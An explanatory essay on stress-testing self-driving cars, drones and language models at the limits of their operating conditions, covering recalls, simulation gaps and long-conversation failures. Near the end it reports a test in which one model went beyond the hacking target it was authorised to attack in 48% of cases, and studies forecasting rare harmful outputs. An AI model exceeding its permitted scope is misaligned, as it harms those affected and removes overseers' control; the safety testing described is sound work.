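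Something similar seems to have happened on freeways. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June 2026 with its construction-zone remedy in place. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November after some had entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo issued a separate recall the same day over cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

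Koopman warns that training a system on a failure does not always remove it. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, which has no separate rule for school buses that an engineer could correct, but admits that this is speculation. Whatever the cause, a company that finds a fault in the field should test the repaired system as if it were new, ideally on a track, where the tester can have a school bus stop in front of the car 300 times.

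### Monitors at the edge of the limits

A more direct safeguard is for the machine to detect when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for. A monitor on the vehicle could do this street by street, whereas weather alerts cover a whole city at once.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) describe a runtime safety check for a car that parks itself. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back to conditions that could cause it, such as fog, poor light or speed. They divide each condition into numerical bands. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and the worst grade of fog is visibility below 60 m. While the car is moving, a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities) combines the current conditions with what engineers know about the detection software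 and its training data. It estimates the probability that the detector is working properly and how uncertain that probability is.

The bands are a first guess, so Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine them with a program that learns rules from simulated runs. Their printed example looks wrong. For one combination of light and sun angle, a rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the car's limits, but the next rule puts speeds above about 57 km/h back within them, provided that it isn't raining too hard. In heavier rain at those speeds, the car is within its limits only when visibility is below about 2.6 km.

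No engineer would write such rules by hand. They may reflect a few simulated runs in which the car happened to do well, and the example is only meant to illustrate the method. But a monitor with limits like these could prompt a car to speed up to return to its design conditions. Someone has to check learned limits against physics before a vehicle relies on them.

A monitor can also watch only the parameters it has been given. The road surfaces listed in this example are wet, snow-covered, or covered in sand and gravel, but not flooded with standing water. And a warning is only as useful as the action that follows it. The San Antonio car in effect issued its own warning when it detected the flood, but it had no safe action to take next.

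### Remote help and the surge

One possible next step is to ask a person. Remote assistants answer questions from driverless cars, such as whether a traffic light is red, and can sometimes move them. Koopman considers them essential to safety, whatever companies say about optional advice, and sets four conditions for the arrangement to work:

1. The car must know when to ask. Learned software tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations it was not trained for.
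2. The assistant must understand the situation, which may mean looking at what happened before the call. A "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back will not be in the current picture.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or more.
4. Assistants will sometimes be wrong, and the car can't correct them. Companies therefore need to train and monitor them well enough to keep dangerous mistakes rare.

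A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested these conditions on a large scale. Waymo's cars needed a person's confirmation before crossing junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes the San Francisco Chronicle's report that hundreds of requests overwhelmed the system and 1,600 cars stalled.

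The cars met the requirement to ask for help, perhaps too readily. A dark traffic light is also fairly easy to understand from a camera image, and the Chronicle's account mentions no wrong answers. The arrangement broke down over time. Each assistant could presumably have handled any one of these cars, but not all of them at once.

This can happen suddenly, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 1,600 cars share 50 assistants and each answer takes half a minute. On an ordinary day, a car asks for help once every two hours of driving. In the power cut, it reaches a dark junction every two minutes of driving.

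| Situation | Requests answered per minute | Assistants busy | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 50 assistants | 13 | 7 | Almost none |
| Power cut, 50 assistants | 100 | 50 | 13.5 minutes |
| Power cut, with enough assistants to avoid a queue | 640 | 320 | Almost none |

Fifty assistants can give 100 answers a minute, so each of the 1,600 cars gets an answer every 16 minutes. In that time it drives for two minutes, waits at a junction for 13.5 minutes and spends half a minute getting its answer. The day before the power cut, the company would have seemed to have seven times as many assistants as it needed.

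Even if the assistants took half as long to answer, each car would still wait nearly six minutes. If the cars requested help at only one dark junction in ten, 50 assistants would be enough, but the cars would cross the other nine without it. The company would then be relying on the software to identify the difficult junction, a problem Koopman considers far from solved.

Floods put more strain on the assistants' control over the car. In Atlanta, a Waymo agent twice had to reverse Knudsen's car out of the water, and succeeded both times. In San Francisco in November, Amy Gutierrez's car stopped on Fell Street, and three specialists took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane, according to the Chronicle. A car stuck like that takes up at least as much of the assistants' time as 60 questions about traffic lights.

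Ordinary testing would not reveal any of this, because a trial of one car, or of a hundred cars on a normal day, never produces the queue. The number of cars requesting help at once is an operating parameter like wind speed or payload, and a company could test it at its maximum by having parked cars send requests at the rate expected in a power cut and timing the answers. Koopman wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes in the same way before they experience one. A thorough drill would also cut off the mobile network, since a large earthquake could leave every car needing help and unable to request it.

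## Whether simulated and laboratory failures match those in the field

A drill with parked cars would help Waymo only if the queue it produced resembled the one in a real power cut. Every simulated or laboratory test relies on such a resemblance. Testers can check for it by running the same system, or planting the same fault, in two settings and comparing the results.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call it a false alarm when a system fails an artificial test but would not fail in reality, and false confidence when it passes the test but would fail in reality. False alarms lead engineers to waste time on faults in the simulator. This table uses invented numbers for 100 scenarios, each run once in simulation and once on a track.

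| Invented numbers | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 (false alarms) |
| Passes in simulation | 8 (false confidence) | 72 |

The car fails 20 of the 100 scenarios in simulation and 20 on the track, but not all of the failures are in the same scenarios. The simulator missed 8 of the track failures and produced 8 failures that did not occur on the track, so comparing only the totals would make it look perfect. The results agree in 84 scenarios, but a simulator that passed the car in every scenario would still agree with the track in 80.

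### One small car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car around the same indoor obstacle courses in four settings. The first was entirely simulated. In the second, the real car moved around the room while its software saw only simulated images. In the third, the software saw the real room with simulated obstacles added to the picture. The fourth was entirely real.

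They tested two driving programs. One is a neural network, trained on 50 real laps in the first room, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other finds obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor and plans a path around them. The table shows the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Program and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated view | Real car, simulated obstacles | Entirely real |
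|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On an easier course, both programs passed every run in every setting.

For the camera program, the simulator gave false alarms on the hard course and false confidence in the unfamiliar room, so a tester could not have corrected the results by assuming that the simulator was generally too harsh or too lenient. The false alarms probably arose because the program was trained on real images and the simulated ones looked different. Using the real car with a simulated view didn't help, which suggests that the problem came from the simulated images and not from how the car moved.

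The lidar program's failures also came from perception. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The simulated sensor was too clean to cause the mistakes the real one caused.

Eight runs is a small sample. If the lidar program were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all four failures would still occur in the real runs about one time in 26. The match between the last two columns is also weaker than it looks, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with any failure rate from about 16% to 84%. The collisions did happen in the same place in both settings, which strengthens the evidence for a match.

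### Blurred, darkened and doctored images

*Mind the Gap!* (2021), an older study, covered more conditions with a car of the same type, at one-sixteenth scale. It altered the camera images while the car drove, using 19 effects such as blur, noise and low contrast, each at five strengths. With three driving networks, this made 285 tests, each run both in simulation and on the physical car. The study scored each failure by how badly and how early the car left the track. The score was the same in both settings in 58% of the tests, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

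The 58% is a strict measure because a car that leaves the track slightly later gets a different score. If only pass or fail counts, the simulated and physical results agreed in roughly 85% of the tests, judging from the study's figures. But the car failed about 70% of the tests in each setting, so even unrelated results would have agreed nearly 60% of the time by chance. Of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the physical car failed 25.

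Simulation and reality disagreed most on changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. The cars failed 27 of these 45 tests in simulation and 38 in reality. But they did worse in simulation when the researchers added a pattern to the images, calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. None of these 36 attacks did more harm on the physical car than in simulation, and 16 did less. One network failed under 8 of its 12 attacks in simulation and none in reality, perhaps because the noise in real images disrupted the pattern.

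### Ten faults planted in a drone

Simulations can also give misleading results for software that doesn't use machine learning. For *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025), Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio planted ten faults, one at a time, in the software of a Crazyflie, a small open-source drone. They attempted the same ten-second flight with each fault in three settings. In the first, an emulated processor ran the software and a program simulated the flight. In the second, the drone's own processor ran the software but the flight was still simulated, and in the third, the drone actually flew.

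Six of the ten faults disturbed the real flight.

| Setting | Real failures reproduced | Real failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated processor, simulated flight | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Real processor, simulated flight | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adding real hardware to the simulation made the test miss more failures. To feed simulated readings to the real processor, the researchers had to bypass the code that reads the drone's motion sensor, and two of the faults were in that code. One swapped two bytes in each acceleration reading, and the other swapped two axes of rotation. Both made the real drone crash immediately. Purpose-built test hardware could have made the bypass unnecessary.

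The emulated processor, by contrast, ran the code that reads the sensor, but it distorted the software's timing, which caused two of its three false alarms. It also took up to 12 hours to simulate the ten seconds.

The drone's clock ticked 800 times a second instead of 1,000, but only the real flight revealed the fault. In both artificial settings, the same clock also set the pace of the simulated physics, so the simulated world slowed down with the drone. Mandrioli and colleagues recommend testing in several settings that leave out different things rather than making one setting very detailed.

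An earlier study of drone software had more encouraging results for simulation. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined 228 bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot. Only 10 depended on physical hardware, and four of those affected only the lights and sounds. Another 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind or a person throwing the plane into the air. They concluded that most of the bugs were easy to reproduce in simulation, though they had expected most to be hard.

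They reached this view mainly by reading the bug fixes, and ran the faulty software in only some cases. For many bugs, they could not tell whether someone had found them in the field or in simulation. Simple bugs may also be over-represented because they are easier to report and fix.

Reproducing a known failure is also easier than finding it. Of the 228 bugs, 81 appeared only with particular software settings, so a simulation that used other settings would have missed them. After the ExoMars lander crashed in October 2016, investigators reproduced the crash in simulation, but by then they knew which circumstances to recreate.

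### The same test, different verdicts

Comparing single runs assumes that a repeated test gives the same result, which developers can't rely on. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), a survey of 82 robotics developers, lists a lack of reproducibility among the main obstacles to using simulation. One common cause is that the simulator and the robot's software run as separate programs, so the timing of messages between them can vary slightly from run to run.

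If a scenario's outcome varies from run to run, simulation and field tests can disagree even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose a car fails a scenario in 30% of runs, both in simulation and on the track. A tester who runs it once in each setting will get two different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Testers can address this by repeating the scenario and comparing failure rates, but this takes many runs. Even 50 in each setting would measure the difference between the two rates only to within about 18 percentage points.

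Mandrioli and colleagues avoided instability in their artificial settings by advancing the simulated flight one millisecond at a time, in step with the software. This also kept the simulation in time with the drone's slow clock, which hid the clock's fault. A less tightly controlled simulation might have exposed the fault, but its results would have been harder to repeat.

The researchers' real drone was less predictable. It crashed in 4 of 30 flights with no planted fault. The cause was unclear, but a moving part in its motion sensor may have stuck. A tester who saw only one crash could easily have mistaken a mechanical failure for the effect of a planted fault, so the researchers repeated the flights that had ended in an immediate crash.

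Another inconsistency can make field failures hard to replay. Li and colleagues asked whether an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from the beginning also completes it when started partway through, as testers usually assume. Most of the eight autopilots they tested lacked this consistency or the related one discussed earlier, that passing a hard test implies passing an easier one. An engineer who starts a simulation three seconds before a real accident may therefore see the software behave differently than it did in the field, even if the simulator reproduces the road exactly.

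### Why the gap widens at the extremes

Engineers fit a simulator's physics to measurements taken mostly in ordinary conditions. Suppose they measure a drone's air resistance at about 5 m/s and assume it grows in proportion to speed. The simulator will be nearly right at 5.5 m/s. But air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so at 15 m/s it is about nine times as great as at 5 m/s, while the simulator makes it only three times as great.

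The simulated small car also strayed further from the real car's route on a path with a sharp turn (0.38 m) than on a straight path (0.07 m). Its turning circle was 45% too tight to the left but only 14% too tight to the right. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulated car had been calibrated on right turns.

Sensors can also make different kinds of errors in extreme conditions. A simple simulator adds a small random error to a perfect reading, as in the study of the commercial truck. In heavy rain or fog, a lidar may detect droplets as an object, and a low sun can wipe out part of a camera image. Making the random error larger does not reproduce these effects.

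Correcting the simulator requires real measurements at the extremes, which researchers often have practical reasons to avoid. Mandrioli and colleagues flew the Crazyflie at a height of half a metre and moved it 20 cm at a time, because its sensors perform worse at greater heights and during larger movements. Lambertenghi and colleagues kept the throttle low in straight-driving tests so that the car stayed in view of the tracking cameras. Both choices made the results easier to interpret, but they left the comparisons weakest at the extremes, which are the main concern of edge-case testing.

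Comparing artificial weather with natural weather is even harder. In *Mind the Gap!*, the researchers used filters to add fog and rain to the images in both settings, so any agreement between the settings does not show that artificial weather matches natural weather. A fair comparison of chamber fog with natural fog would use the same sensor and target in both. The fogs would need similar droplet sizes as well as the same visibility, because droplets of different sizes scatter light differently. Researchers can't control natural fog, so it is more practical to measure a fog outdoors first and then try to reproduce it in the chamber.

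The "real" tests in the small-car and Crazyflie comparisons took place in laboratories, on indoor tracks or in short indoor flights. These studies therefore test the gap between simulation and the laboratory, and the gap between the laboratory and a public road or open sky may be larger. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that mixed traffic is often hard to reproduce at miniature test sites, which also may not capture the disturbances that affect radio links outdoors.

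### How much a match is worth

When a failure has the same cause in both settings, the simulator evidently reproduces that cause, and engineers can use the simulator to look for variations of the failure and test a repair. Matching failure counts are much weaker evidence. With the simulated view, the lidar-guided car failed two of its eight runs, which was closer to the four real failures than the result from pure simulation. But it hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place, so an engineer who studied those two runs could have fixed the wrong problem.

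Passing a test both in simulation and on the road may mean even less than failing it in both. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. A careful car and a reckless one would both pass in simulation and on the road, so the matching results would not show how either responds to a red light.

More realistic simulated images do not necessarily make test results more accurate. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, 94% measured the gap between simulation and reality or checked a method for reducing it. Only 61 used more than one type of measure, such as the quality of the sensor data together with the car's behaviour. A study that compares only images can show that simulated rain looks right, but not that the car brakes for the same pedestrians as it would in real rain.

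A match between simulated and field failures also applies only to the software that was tested. On the hard course, the same simulator erred in opposite directions for the camera and lidar programs, so a developer who replaces one with the other can't rely on the earlier comparison.

### Combining many cheap tests with a few real ones

An imperfect simulator can still help a tester choose a small number of tests to run on the real system. In *Mind the Gap!*, the driving networks estimated their own uncertainty. The simulated car passed 86 tests, and the researchers picked out 42 of them in which the network had been relatively uncertain. Repeating only those on the physical car would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures that the simulation missed, whereas 42 tests picked at random would have exposed about 12.

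To estimate a failure rate, testers can use a statistical technique called control variates. They run some scenarios in both settings and many more in simulation only, then correct the real result for how hard the paired scenarios happened to be:

estimate = real failure rate + β × (simulated rate in the extra runs − simulated rate in the paired runs)

The multiplier β depends on how closely the two verdicts go together. With *n* paired scenarios and *k* extra ones, its best value is

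β = *k*/(*n* + *k*) × (covariance of the two verdicts ÷ variance of the simulated verdict)

Take the invented table of 100 paired scenarios, and suppose that the car fails 24% of another 900 scenarios in simulation. The calculation has four steps:

1. The covariance is the share of scenarios that failed in both settings minus the product of the two failure rates, or 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.08.
2. The variance of the simulated verdict is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and 0.08 ÷ 0.16 = 0.5.
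3. The multiplier β is 900/1,000 × 0.5 = 0.45.
4. The estimate is 20% + 0.45 × (24% − 20%) = 21.8%.

The 100 paired scenarios were slightly easier than average in simulation, so they were probably a little easy for the real car too, and the estimated failure rate goes up. This correction works even if the simulator produces too many failures, because that error raises both simulated rates alike and cancels out on average, provided that the paired and extra scenarios are random draws from the same mix.

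The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two verdicts. The technique multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ² × *k*/(*n* + *k*), which gives these results for 100 paired and 900 extra scenarios:

| Correlation ρ | Real runs that would give the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 102 |
| 0.5 (as in the invented table) | 129 |
| 0.9 | 369 |

At a correlation of 0.5, 900 simulated runs add as much information as 29 extra runs on the track. That may be worthwhile if a track run takes a day and a simulated one costs a few cents. But the correlation can't be measured without real failures. If the car fails only once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 paired runs will contain no real failure, in which case the measured covariance is zero and the simulated runs add no information.

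Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to finding failures in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*. Their program predicts which scenarios the expensive system will fail, corrects the prediction using results from a cheaper system, and chooses scenarios of different kinds. They acknowledge that the guarantee that errors cancel on average no longer strictly applies, because the program chooses scenarios deliberately.

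In tests on four tasks, the benefit of the easily obtained results depended on the correlation, as the formula predicts. In a task that paired real driving images with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and 24% of the chosen scenarios were failures when the program used the easily obtained results, compared with 17% without them. In a task that paired two kinds of driving simulation, the correlation was only about 0.15 where failures occurred. The program found slightly fewer failures in this task with the easily obtained results (32%) than without them (35%), although the failures it found with them were more varied.

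Only one task involved new runs on a physical machine, a four-legged robot told to walk at a given speed in three directions of movement. The simulated robot used a different controller from the real one, so differences between their results could come from the software as well as from the move to hardware. About 60% of the 30 real runs, the first 10 of which were random, ended in failure, compared with 50% for a rival method. Parashar and colleagues repeated the experiment only twice, and the difference between the methods is within the variation between repeats.

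The failures came from high requested speeds. The robot walked inside a square of cardboard boxes, and at those speeds it soon got close to a box, where its obstacle avoidance stopped it. This counted as a failure to keep up the requested speed. The robot might have passed in a larger square.

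## Extremes in language models and AI agents

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has operating parameters with a minimum and a maximum, although top speed and lowest operating temperature are not among them. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser.

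| Parameter | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | An empty message | The full context window, a million tokens for some models |
| Turns in a conversation, or steps in a task | One | No natural limit, though operators often set one |
| Running time | A single reply | Hours or days, long after the context window has filled |
| Tools | None | As many as the operator connects |
| Agents working together | One | As many as the operator pays for |
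| Volume of use | One response | Billions of responses a day |

An agent can keep working after its context window fills because its software summarises the work so far and restarts from the summary. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier work. To test an agent at its maximum running time, a tester therefore has to take it through several restarts rather than fill the window only once.

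Unlike the weight of a parcel given to a machine, the content of a request to a language model can't be ordered from low to high. No request lies between one for a cake recipe and one for tax advice, so a tester can't raise the content in steps until the model fails, or use halving to find where its behaviour changes. Feldt and Dobslaw's quotient, the change in output divided by the change in input, needs a distance between inputs, but adding the word "not" barely changes a text and can reverse its meaning. Most failures of language models therefore have no edge to test, and testers have to sample requests or search for ones that cause failures.

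### Long inputs

The simplest way to test a model on a long input is to ask it to find something in the input. One widely used version hides eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this test and others to measure eight abilities in 26 models, at input lengths that doubled at each step from 8,000 tokens to a million.

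Each model received one overall score for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and another for inputs of up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average, but the drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. When a model's context window was too short for a test, the testers cut out the middle of the text, so part of the drop may come from text that the model never received.

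A model could also lose one ability and keep another. GPT-5.2's score for finding the right reply fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning a task from examples in the input stayed at about 98. The model ranked fourth on the shorter range and eighth on the longer one, so a buyer who tested only up to 128,000 tokens would have overestimated how well it compared with its rivals.

The effect has nearly disappeared in newer models when the task is to find information. OpenAI reports scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on its version of the eight-request test between 512,000 and one million tokens. Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

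Other abilities have improved less. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested 30 models on tasks whose answers appear nowhere in the input. In one, the input describes balls under cups and then a long series of swaps, and the model has to work out where the balls end up. An agent needs the same ability, called state tracking, when it edits the same files many times. In another task, the model is given a chess player's past games and has to predict that player's next move from a new position.

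Scores on these tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recalled facts almost perfectly, but often did no better than a naive guess on the cups task and two similar ones.

A rough calculation suggests that long state-tracking tasks are so hard because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting each swap wrong, and errors never cancel out, it has a 37% chance of being right after 1,000 swaps and less than a 1% chance after 5,000. The Patriot's clock failed in a similar way, through an error that was negligible at each tick but accumulated over time.

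The chess result is harder to excuse because more games should make the player's habits easier to learn. Some models improved at first as the input grew, then got worse. Models that write out their reasoning did better when allowed more tokens for it, up to about 16,000, but hardly improved beyond that.

Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code to solve the state-tracking tasks, but an agent in practice could write a short program to follow the cups. The restriction is reasonable for work that no simple program can track, but it makes the results a poor guide to what an agent with tools can do. Yen and colleagues also ran the leading models on only 50 examples per task, and those models did not include GPT-6 Astra.

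Long inputs can also make models invent more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things not in the documents 3% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12% at 128,000. One model lost no accuracy, so the effect is not inevitable at these lengths.

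None of these tests used very short inputs. ATLAS and LEAPS both start at 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 English words. Very short inputs raise a different problem because the model has to guess what the user left out, and such guesses cause much of the trouble in long conversations.

### Long conversations

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) takes tasks that models handle well in one message and splits each into pieces. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, then reveals one fact per turn, with the melting last. A model that answers before the last fact arrives will say three hours instead of the correct five.

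Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the model got information in stages than when it got everything at once. The paper also reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%, so the two figures were evidently averaged differently. The scoring was generous, since a conversation counted as a success if any of the model's attempts was right.

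To check whether the splitting was to blame, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. They compared each model's best and worst conversations on the same task. The best conversations were only slightly worse than with a single message, but the gap between best and worst was much larger. A tester who ran each conversation only once could easily have seen a good one and missed the bad ones.

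Models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then held on to them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiment removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation but kept the user's messages. When this corrected the answer, the earlier replies had often misled the model, for instance when a detail it had invented in one turn carried over into the next.

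Newer models still show the effect. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the conversations harder by letting the simulated user change direction. Each conversation contained two new facts, two corrections and two changes of task, and ended with the same request as the original single message, so that the original answer key still applied. These are the percentages of tasks solved with one message and after the six changes:

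| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The maths column is the most striking because the problems are at primary-school level. The software column needs more caution because it covers only 50 tasks, and GPT 5.5's loss is just three of them. GPT 5.1's zero comes from a different limit. It used up the 100 tool calls that the testers allowed per turn, mostly on looking through files. DeepSeek lost nothing, but Tack and colleagues had given it 200 calls per turn because it ran into the limit more readily. The column therefore partly measures how each agent behaves at its tool-call limit.

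In the *ToolTurns* test (November 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Some of this drop may come from the grading, because the judging model could not see earlier tool results and may have treated correctly reused information as unsupported. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at keeping track of the original request when the user adds to it, but its announcement gives no score for this.

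Most of the drop in performance seems to happen close to the minimum number of turns. Laban and colleagues saw a drop in conversations of only two turns, and in *ToolTurns* every model's performance fell most at the first follow-up and changed little at the second. Boundary-value analysis would have caught this, because it would test a two-turn conversation. Further turns can still lower performance if the user keeps making changes. Tack and colleagues found that accuracy on the maths problems kept falling as they added changes.

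Language models often answer from documents that a search program finds, and conversation can also disrupt the search. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. The method that did best with single questions lost the most. For some search methods, repeating the user's earlier messages nearly closed the gap.

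### One response in ten million

Suppose a model does something harmful in one response out of 10 million. A test of 10,000 responses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a harmful one. In a billion responses, the operator should expect about 100 harmful ones. By the clean-record formula used earlier for road miles, a tester would need 30 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

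A language model can give different responses to the same request because it picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. A tester who can see those probabilities, or who repeats a request many times, can measure how close the model came to a bad response even if it never gave one, much as a near miss on the road shows how close a car came to a crash.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict failures in large-scale use from small tests. Their method has four steps:

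1. For each test request, measure the probability *p* of the bad response.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest scores and fit a straight line to the score against the logarithm of how rare such a request is (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on).
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in service.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Here is an invented example in which −ln *p* halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

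| Number of requests | −ln *p* for the riskiest one | Its chance of a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

Trying 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have found nothing, but a set of 100,000 probably includes one that works about once in seven tries.

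Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

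In most of these experiments, the "bad response" was one particular sentence, because its probability is quick to calculate. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the true risk is higher. A smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key word also produced good forecasts, but it required sampling each request at least 100 times.

The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that this assumption may fail when attackers adapt to the model or when people find new uses for it. The largest extrapolation they could check was to about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

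Another approach holds the request fixed and estimates how often the model's random choices lead to disaster. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) do this with importance sampling in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, using an altered copy of the model where the drone example used stronger gusts. They retrain the copy until it often produces the rare event, then weight its outputs to correct for the increased frequency.

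If retraining pushes the copy too strongly towards the event, the copy produces it in only one or two ways, and the estimate leaves out the others. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy for departing from the original, and adjust the penalty during training according to how uneven the weights have become.

They tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Most were simple, such as a given word appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens, which let them calculate the true probability by other means. For events with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 outputs were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling would have needed 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 outputs, but with all computation counted, the method still needed only about 1/950 as much as plain sampling.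 Plain sampling was more efficient for more common events. For one that happened about once in 400 outputs, the method took some 60 times as much computation.

These tests were much simpler than estimating the chance that an agent deletes a company's database. The larger of the two models has 2.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the gains were smaller on it than on the other. Length is probably the bigger obstacle. If the copy and the original differ by 1% in the probability of each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000, which is a modest length for an agent's work. Yang and colleagues also warn that similar weights don't prove that an estimate is good, since the copy may have missed an important way the event can happen, like the gusts from the drone's other side.

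### A simulated shop and a real one

Most tests of language models are closer to a laboratory trial than to a field trial. The tester writes the situation, plays or simulates the people in it, and can run it again. Testers can also build a test in response to a real incident, much as an engineer might rebuild a crash on a track. OpenAI did this after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and measures how often the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

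A drop from 48% to zero is too large to be chance, but it is evidence only about the kind of situation tested. A model can learn to respect the limits of a hacking exercise without learning to respect limits in general, just as a car can learn to brake for the standard test dummy without learning to brake for pedestrians in general.

Tests built from real users' messages come closer to field conditions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses medical questions and follow-ups that real patients wrote. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Unlike simulated conversations, these have no single-message version for comparison, so the scores may have fallen simply because the follow-ups were harder to answer than the first questions.

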